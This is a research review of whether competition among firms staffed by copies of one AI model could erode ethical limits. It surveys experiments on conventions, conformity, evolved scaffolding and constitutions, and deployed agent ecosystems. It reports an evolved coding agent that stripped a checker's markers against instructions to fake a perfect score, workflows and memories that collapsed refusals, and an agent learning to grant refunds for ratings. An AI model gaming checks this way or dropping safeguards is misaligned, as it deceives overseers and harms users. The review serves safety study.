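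The transcripts suggest that how managers write sub-tasks is a better place to look for inherited variation. Two firms with identical charts and benign prompts could still differ in whether managers must repeat the client's limits in every ticket. The 90 consultancies did not differ in this, so the practice that seems most likely to matter remains untested.

Much of the variation the researchers saw was between runs of the same organization. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times, and the runs differed because the models' answers vary by chance and the agents wrote to different colleagues. These differences disappear when a run ends, unless someone saves part of it. If a firm reused the contact list from its most profitable run, it might carry over to later projects a chance arrangement in which nobody wrote to the agent who had objected.

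None of these experiments included selection over generations. The researchers set up each organization, scored its output and stopped. No organization founded another, and none started with the records of a more successful one. The results show that organizations built from the same model can differ in ways that selection might favor, but not how large those differences would become under selection.

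### Conventions that form among copies

Groups of copies can also develop habits that nobody wrote into a template. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), populations of 24 copies of one model play a naming game in which two randomly chosen copies each pick a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both copies gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each copy remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

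Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, and three of the four did so within about 15 rounds. Every letter would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some much more often than others, even when single copies of a model had shown no preference.

A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. A fresh copy of the model Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After two failed attempts, a copy switched to the letter its partner had just used 85% of the time when that letter was M, but only 45% of the time when it was Q. As copies accumulated such experiences, M became the more common choice.

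So the weights already disposed the model to show this preference after particular histories, and the group produced those histories. A tester who examined only fresh copies would have missed it. An AI firm's agents could likewise behave well in their first week and differently after certain kinds of setback.

The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on.

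Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results are less surprising than they look. They say the simulation's code makes agreement easier because, after a match, it limits an agent's options to the word that worked. They also suspect that the models recognize the game from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had just succeeded. The models were worse at predicting that everyone would converge.

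In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that this advice could prevent a population from agreeing, since different pairs would get stuck on different letters. Every model they asked also answered that it faced a single opponent. Knowing the theory of coordination games gives an agent no reason to favor M over Q, or to abandon a letter the population has settled on because a minority uses another.

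The reply is convincing about the shared bias but less so about convergence, which a learned habit of repeating successes might help to produce. The dispute matters less for AI firms than for social scientists who want to use models as substitutes for people. Training data would also influence the agents in a firm, and a convention would affect customers in the same way whether the agents developed it themselves or recalled it from training.

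*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, extended the result to more meaningful words by testing four models on eleven pairs, such as "her" and "his". Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single copies already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference that single copies lacked. For two of the models, populations settled on "her", and for the other two they settled on "his", although single copies of all four had nearly the same initial leaning.

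They also varied the size of the population, replacing each model with a table of its choice probabilities so that they could simulate very large groups. In small populations, either word could win through early luck. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Small firms staffed by the same model could settle on different conventions by chance, which would give selection some variation to act on. Very large firms would tend to settle on the same convention, which would leave no variation, unless their templates, customers or histories led them to different ones.

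### Groups that hold a view their members lean against

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, where models lean toward one side of a pair. In each simulation, 50 copies of one model start with assigned opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen copy sees what all the others support and states which opinion it supports, with no memory of earlier steps.

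Let $m$ be the share of copies supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of a copy choosing the first opinion nearly always follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly copies follow the majority and $h$ measures the model's own leaning toward the first opinion.

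Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, a copy chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves toward it. But if 90% of the group already supports the second opinion, $m$ is −0.8, and a copy chooses the first only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who currently support it, so the group moves further from its members' leaning. With a slightly stronger leaning of $h = 0.3$, a copy in the same group chooses the first opinion 12% of the time, and the group gradually returns to it.

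In the simulations, a large initial majority sometimes kept a group from moving to the opinion it reached from an even split. When copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they always moved toward self-identification. When 90% started in favor of biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed there. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy. Gemma groups could get stuck on the initial majority's opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for groups of the ChatGPT version tested.

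De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment. They define it relative to the choice the group makes when it starts evenly split, so the term implies no ethical judgment about either opinion.

Temporary members can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. In one simulation, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the opinion the newcomers had imposed, even though none of the remaining agents remembered them and no weights had changed. The paper warns about small numbers of manipulators, but the added agents made up about 41% of the enlarged group.

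Two firms with identical members and templates could therefore hold opposite positions because of their histories. If a firm opened a branch by sending a random sample of its agents with their current opinions, the branch would probably inherit the majority view. Firms could then differ in ways their branches inherit, even if their written instructions were identical. The simulations contain no competition between groups, so they can't show whether one position would spread. Stating an opinion also has no consequences for an agent, and copies might be less willing to follow a majority that was violating an ethical limit in real work.

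Members changing their opinions one at a time would have trouble getting the group out of a trapped position, because each looks at the majority before choosing. A secret ballot might help. In the first numerical example, the group settles with about 94% of its members supporting the second opinion. If each copy had to answer without seeing the others' views, and treated the lack of information like an even split, about 69% would choose the first.

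## Experiments that select the scaffolding around an unchanged model

Engineers already apply selection to scaffolding, partly because retraining a model is expensive. A search program varies the prompts, workflow, memory or code around a model whose weights stay fixed, scores the variants on a set of tasks, and builds new variants from those that scored well. *PACE* (2026) does this for small models. It treats an agent as a pair $(P, C)$, where $P$ is the agent's text, such as system prompts and task instructions, and $C$ is its control logic, such as the code that checks an answer or retries after a failure. It searches for the pair with the highest average score within a cost limit.

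As with other experiments on unchanged weights, the results apply to fixed-value agents only where the new scaffolding leaves the copies' goals alone.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system evolves a coding agent, which uses a language model to fix bugs and write software. It works as follows:

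1. The archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, though only by overwriting a whole file. The archive later holds every working variant, and nothing ever leaves it.
2. The program picks parents from the archive at random, with odds that favor agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
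4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the top performers get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. With no offspring, an agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.50, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.050, and the two are about equally likely to become parents. Markets have no such rule. A successful firm can go on opening branches, so a market would probably lose variety that this program keeps.

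After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had gained finer editing tools, and it now made several attempts and chose the best one. The best score was only 23.0% when the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, and 39.7% when they always modified the top scorer. Keeping mediocre variants seems to have mattered, since scores dropped twice along the best agent's line of descent. But a run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark.

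On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. One would expect this after picking the highest of many noisy scores. A firm that copied last year's most profitable template could earn less than it expected for the same reason.

The evolved scaffolding sometimes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the search, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the gain after changing the model was only about one percentage point. So an AI firm that replaced all its agents with a newer model might keep the advantage of an old practice, but it would have to test whether the practice still helped.

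### A perfect score without doing the task

In another run, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote out a test command and a successful result as plain text, without running anything. To make this detectable, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the program that checked for this from the agent.

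One variant achieved the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for in the code, despite an instruction not to change them, so the program found nothing even though the model still had the original fault. Another variant did reduce the problem but scored 1.67, so a program that kept the highest scorer would have chosen the first.

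The model that made the edit may not have meant to cheat. Its comment in the code calls the change a switch to a "structured format", which could have been a sincere attempt to tidy the records. The edit raised the score either way, just as the terse firms grow whether or not anyone meant to leave out the limits. However, Zhang and colleagues found that such cases were more common when agents could see the checking program, which suggests that some weren't accidents.

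Hiding the check wasn't enough, because it relied on markers in code that the agent could edit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its scaffolding, and puts every safeguard in parts the agent can't modify. An AI firm could follow the same rule if it counted how often its finished work respects a limit, and did the counting outside the templates that compete to be copied.

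### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-improvement affects safety. In one set of experiments, models retrained themselves on data or tasks they had generated, and their safety declined. Those results are weak evidence about fixed-value agents, because the weights changed. In the other experiments, only the memory, tools or workflow changed.

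| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies drawn from past coding jobs | Refuses requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory: strategies drawn from past coding jobs | Produces the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of automated search | Refuses requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of automated search | Produces the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |
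| Tools: agents write tools and reuse them | Handles a later, riskier task unsafely | not measured | 65.5% |

The workflow experiment is the closest to selection among organizations. A search program called AFlow started with a single copy of the model Qwen2.5-72B answering each request and scored new workflows on ordinary programming problems. In the best workflow, three copies wrote separate solutions and a further step chose among them, and nothing in this workflow looked dangerous.

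Refusals may have become so rare because the final step selected any available answer over a refusal. If each of three copies independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three refuse only $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Such a step could therefore account for nearly the whole drop, even if each copy were as willing to refuse as before. The match may be partly coincidence, since copies tend to refuse the same requests. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step favored more detailed answers, which could be more harmful. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

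The loss of refusals resembles what Shen and colleagues saw in their consultancies, where work continued without the agents that objected, but here a search for better programming scores produced the arrangement. The experiment followed one search with one model and did not compare the resulting workflow with those the search rejected. A randomly added step that chooses among several answers might reduce refusals just as much.

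The memory experiment involved more learning than selection. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B distilled strategies from three rounds of programming work, then received harmful requests with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate to only 66.9%.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models acted against the interests of users or owners in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records, this figure measures how easily models learn a bad lesson from such records but doesn't indicate how often such lessons would arise on their own.

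In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The agent's goals may have stayed the same while it learned a false rule about how to achieve them. If a firm copied the memory of its best-rated agent into every branch, the rule would then spread through selection rather than through each agent's own learning.

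To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents based on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might write a program to unpack an archive of files, then reuse it on an archive that could contain a trap. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of those cases the tool itself was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The researchers did not compare these agents with agents that write a new tool each time, so reuse may not have made matters worse. But a faulty tool in a firm's shared files is an inherited practice that every new branch would start with.

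Agents also accepted harmful code from outside. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to 69.0%. A similar instruction in the evolved workflow's final step had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate of harmful code from 83.1% to 77.5%.

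### Rules evolved for a group

Other researchers have applied this kind of search to the rules of a whole group. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B on a small grid, in two teams with different building projects. The copies gather materials, deposit them, send messages, and can attack or steal. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the copy that has deposited the least, so a copy can improve its chances of survival by harming another. All six follow the same list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution.

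The search kept three populations of ten constitutions each. For 30 rounds, a language model rewrote mostly the better ones, and every five rounds the best moved between populations. The score was

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C,$$

where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ is the share of copies that survive, and $C$ is the frequency of aggression. The simulation always eliminates four of the six copies, so $S$ cannot exceed 0.6.

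| Constitution | Score | Progress | Aggression | Share of actions spent on messages and other social acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the other team and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

Under different rules, groups running on the same weights ranged from constant fighting to none at all. The sabotage rules probably changed what the copies were trying to do, so they are a poor guide to agents with fixed values. The evolved rules are mostly practical instructions, such as to deposit materials immediately and move toward whatever the team lacks most.

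Kumar and colleagues present the evolved constitution, which outperformed the others, as evidence that a search can discover cooperative norms. But the short "helpful, harmless and honest" rules also prevented all aggression, so the improvement over them came entirely from productivity. The evolved rules were slightly more permissive, since they allow a copy to retaliate if attacked, while the human-written rules forbid all harm.

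The search also nearly eliminated communication, which the score did not reward. Silence saved time in this game because each copy could predict what the others would do. In a firm, agents also use messages to tell each other that a limit is missing. A search for productivity could remove this way of fixing the problem without anyone intending it.

### Evolved rules and rules chosen by vote

A fixed-value agent could also help write its group's rules. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested how well that works in *Internal vs. External*. Some groups of six copies followed an evolved constitution, others started without rules and voted on amendments every ten turns, and a third set had no constitution. The groups played the grid game, a trading game and a public goods game. The public goods game was like Willis and colleagues', but each copy got ten tokens per round and the multiplier was 1.5.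 A copy could also pay one token to take three from another.

Evolved rules did better than voted rules in the public goods game (a score of 0.472 compared with 0.376) and on the grid. In trading, neither kind of rule made a clear difference. The evolved rules for the public goods game were to contribute everything and to pay to punish any copy that contributed less. In 30 trials across the three games, no voting group proposed that members should pay to punish each other. The voters preferred measures such as a minimum contribution, without a way to enforce it.

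This bears on whether members could stop competition from imposing a practice they dislike. To refuse it jointly, they would need to enforce the refusal, and these copies didn't propose any enforcement, even in a group of six. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members, but they tested only one model, and another might be less reluctant.

The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the game. With a multiplier of 0.75, every contributed token loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The evolved rules still required the copies to contribute everything and punish those who didn't. Copies under these rules now scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 under voted rules and 0.513 with no rules. The voting copies knew the new multiplier and could adapt to it, but the researchers did not rerun the search. The result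 therefore shows the danger of keeping old rules in new conditions, not that selection adapts badly. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving the first set of rules, then letting the members amend them.

### How the score sets the direction

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) ran the same search over multi-agent scaffolding in two ways. When the search rewarded both safety and capability, scores on safety benchmarks rose by 79.4% on average, and capability stayed the same or improved. When it looked for weaknesses while still rewarding capability, it found scaffolding that was easier to attack. Selection can therefore preserve or strengthen a safeguard if the score includes it.

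If a limit is only one part of a score, selection can still favor breaking it when the other parts rise enough. The score in the grid game gives aggression a weight of -0.2 and progress a weight of 0.5. A constitution that raised aggression by 10 percentage points would therefore score higher if it also raised progress by more than 4 points. The evolved constitution didn't make that trade, but another game might reward it. A firm can avoid the trade-off by making the limit a condition of being copied, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with the ability to edit code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests safety tests that each version must pass before it can produce the next. Such a condition protects the limit only as far as the test measures it, and the variant that removed the markers shows how a test can fail.

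The outcome of selection also depends on whether the score compares a group with its rivals. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions take turns evolving their constitutions against each other. One version of the search rewards a faction's own score, and another rewards its lead over the other faction. Suppose a new rule lowers a faction's score by 0.05 and its opponent's by 0.20. The first version would reject the rule, and the second would adopt it because the lead grows by 0.15.

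Competition for market share resembles the second search, since selection in the Price equation depends on growth relative to the average. A firm gains the most from harming a rival when there are few firms. With only two, it gains all the share that its rival loses, but with a hundred, most of that share goes to other competitors.

### How far these searches are from a market

In all these experiments, a single designer decides what to score and what to copy. This is close to domestication, and it is why adding a safety test works so well. Among independent firms, customers and investors do most of the scoring, and none of them can add a test that the others must use. A developer who sells evolved scaffolding to thousands of firms would be an intermediate case, because the developer's choice of score would affect them all.

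The searches are also short. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench produced 80 variants, of which about 41 worked, and its run against imitated tool calls lasted 150 rounds. AFlow's search lasted 20 rounds, and the search for grid-game constitutions lasted 30. Searches this short can reveal large effects on conduct, but not a practice that spreads slowly because its advantage is small. The searches also measure performance, whereas organizational fitness includes how many offshoots an organization leaves. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, comes closer to measuring this. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making modifications. A designer who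 uses one has less control over how new variants arise.

Most copies of the model could not influence which variant of the scaffolding survived. In the AFlow workflow, a copy that refused could not stop the final step from choosing another copy's answer. Niranjani and colleagues let members vote, but their voting groups did not compete to be copied. None of these experiments combines competition with the ability to amend rules, though fixed-value agents in a market might have both.

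Competition may not always favor organizations of agents over single agents. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) allowed a single agent and groups of agents the same number of calls to a model with 7 billion weights, and its search found no group structure that did better than the single agent. Larger models may gain more from dividing work, as the consultancies in Shen and colleagues' experiments did with Claude Opus 4.1. Where they don't, firms that give each job to a single copy of the model would have the advantage, and fewer limits would get lost between agents.

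## What deployed groups of AI agents show

By 2026 many firms were running AI agents in their daily business, so researchers can look for variation, inheritance and differences in fitness outside the laboratory. Variation and inheritance are easy to find, but nobody has shown differences in fitness, which would mean that some AI organizations outgrow others because of their practices.

### How much firms' setups differ

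For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents for real users and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. About half of the surveyed systems used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens, and some used prompts of more than 10,000. Nearly half ran for fewer than five steps before handing control back to a human, and about a third ran for more than ten.

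Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approvals, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another team lets its agents explore freely, but only in a closed test environment.

Seventeen of the teams wrote their own code instead of using a framework (a ready-made library for building agents), whereas 61% of survey respondents used one. A popular framework gives many firms the same defaults, while private code keeps their practices different and hard to copy.

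Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks. Most of the systems serve human users directly, so some are closer to tools than to organizations. Nobody seems to have surveyed whether deployed agents repeat a client's ethical limits in each sub-task, which is what distinguishes the careful firms from the terse ones.

### Skill files that people copy and edit

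A *skill* is a text file of instructions, often with some code, that an agent uses to do one kind of job, such as editing spreadsheets. Practices can spread between organizations as skills.

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 public skills. About two-thirds closely resembled at least one other skill, and in 95.3% of the matching pairs the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, since people usually change what they copy. One author, for example, kept a 10,600-character spreadsheet workflow intact and added about 2,700 characters, including an instruction to load a personal context file.

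Resemblance doesn't prove copying, because two people may solve the same problem the same way. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but 56.1% of skills still have a close match when the ten most prolific accounts are excluded.

Overall resemblance is also weak evidence that two files share any particular line. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills that contained risky code, such as a password written into the file, and found 16,587 links to similar skills. Only 16% of those links led to a skill with the same kind of risky code. The links don't show which skill came first, so some authors may have removed the code and others added it. An ethical limit could be lost just as easily from a file that otherwise resembles its parent.

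Faults in skill files seem to last. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) found that over 99% of skill files departed from recommended writing practice in at least one way, and that these flaws rarely disappeared in later versions. Many of the flaws may be harmless. Leaving a poor skill in a public registry also takes no effort, so a long list of poor skills doesn't show that agents use them. Wide copying isn't good evidence that a skill works either, since *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites an earlier test in software projects that found limited gains and some worse results.

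### Two protocols that spread quickly

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different firms find each other and hand over tasks.

MCP is widely used. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. He is the protocol's lead maintainer, but an independent count also suggests wide use. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, after filtering out empty, inactive and apparently experimental ones. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic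 AI Foundation, 2026) reported that ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026.

The evidence for A2A is thinner. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organizations grew from about 50 to more than 150 in a year. But an organization can support a standard without using it much. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for the public "agent cards" that list A2A agents' skills, and found 310 valid ones. Agents that work only inside a company or a phone's operating system wouldn't appear in that count.

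MCP and A2A standardize how messages travel but leave their content to each firm. Two firms that use the same protocols can still differ in whether they include ethical limits when they assign sub-tasks, so the spread of these protocols removes little of the variation that matters here. It may also do harm by making it easier to pass sub-tasks to unfamiliar agents, because dividing work was one of the ways Shen and colleagues' consultancies lost ethical limits.

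Shared tools can also make inheritance less exact. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry had changed what they advertised between versions. More worryingly, 4.2% had redirected their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registered identity. A new branch that copies its parent's list of tools exactly may therefore get different tools.

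### Norms on a forum for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion forum meant only for AI agents, with humans as spectators. Feng, Huang and colleagues (*MoltNet*, 2026) collected about a month of its activity, covering 148,335 agents, a million posts and three million comments. They sorted the posts in each of the 189 busiest communities into clusters of similar posts and used a language model to judge whether each cluster followed a clear norm. In 130 of these communities, at least one cluster did.

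The most common practice was a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, in which agents posted short JSON commands in a fixed format. These commands made up 57.2% of all posts. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Of 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, about a third were complaints. One complaint was that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs".

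Selection among groups can explain why a scheme floods a forum over its members' objections only if communities that tolerated the scheme outgrew or outlasted those that did not. We cannot tell that from a count of posts, even though the flood looks like collective drift. Such a large burst of posts in one day also suggests that owners may have set their agents to trade.

It is hard to tell what these agents were trying to do. Owners can give an agent a description of its interests, but only 5.83% of posts closely matched their author's description, and 5% of random pairings would meet the same standard. The match between description and activity also weakened over an agent's first week. Since the description is part of the prompt, this weakening is not evidence that final goals changed.

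Researchers disagree about whether the agents influence each other much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concludes that Moltbook does not yet show robust socialization. Feng and colleagues' figures are consistent with that view, since nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments and 85.6% of agents took part in only one community. Communities could have different norms simply because owners with different interests sent their agents to different communities.

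Human interference is also a problem. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behavior, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many agents in one evaluation, a more controlled setting, had coordinated through a shared message board. This is an example of collective behavior but not of selection.

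### A shop run by copies of one model

Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs have had Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shopkeeper ran on newer models and worked with two other agents, a chief executive based on the same model and a merchandise designer.

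The chief executive was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both agents used the same underlying model. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

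It helped more to require the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. This led to higher prices and more realistic promises, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic also changed the models, prompts and tools over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from this requirement.

The shop opened branches in New York and London because employees there felt left out, when it could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. This is a small, clear case of organizational fitness without good performance, but people decided on the expansion, stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. A few businesses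 set up by one company are still too few to show selection between them.

### What displaces what, and who decides

Some setups have displaced others. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The sponsors agreed to the merger. Because a protocol becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, an early lead may matter more than quality. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had replaced frameworks with their own code. Teams that wrote their own code cited flexibility, simplicity and security.

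The MCP registry illustrates how easily growth can pass for selection. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted its servers twice, 39 days apart. Servers available only on a provider's machines grew by 70.1%, those that users had to install themselves grew by 26.3%, and the whole registry grew by 45.8%. The hosted kind's share rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. If every new server counts as the offspring of an old one of the same kind, the selection term of the Price equation is

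$$0.426 \times \left(\frac{1.701}{1.458} - 1\right) \approx 0.071,$$

which is the entire change. But many of the new servers may come from companies that simply found hosting convenient and copied nobody. In that case the older servers left no offspring, and the calculation has measured a change in founders' preferences.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of the practitioners deployed agents to raise productivity, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) predicts that shared protocols will give companies more freedom to choose providers by cost, performance and speed. Companies choosing on those grounds would give little weight to a limit that protects outsiders. But reliability was the developers' biggest concern, and many teams accepted less capable agents in return for more control over them. For now, that preference probably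 favors setups with more human checks.

Agents may increasingly choose contractors themselves. An A2A agent can read the cards of possible contractors and hire one without human review, which favors agents whose cards are good at getting them hired. Among the 310 public cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found one stating that its crypto-analysis agent "should be the top recommendation". If such a line worked, it would bring in business without improving the service, but they report no evidence that it influenced any agent.

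There appears to be no documented case of collective drift through selection among deployed AI organizations. Humans still choose the models, write or edit most of the prompts, provide the money, and decide which organizations to close. Selection could still act on these organizations, as it does on firms that humans found and run, but human control means that a person who notices a missing limit can often put it back.

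Finding a real case would require records of many firms' templates, which are usually secret, and of each firm's growth, branches and closure. The models would also have to stay the same, which they rarely do for long. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break prompts and workflows built around an old one, so some teams run both at once. When a firm's conduct changes, its models may therefore have changed as well as its practices.
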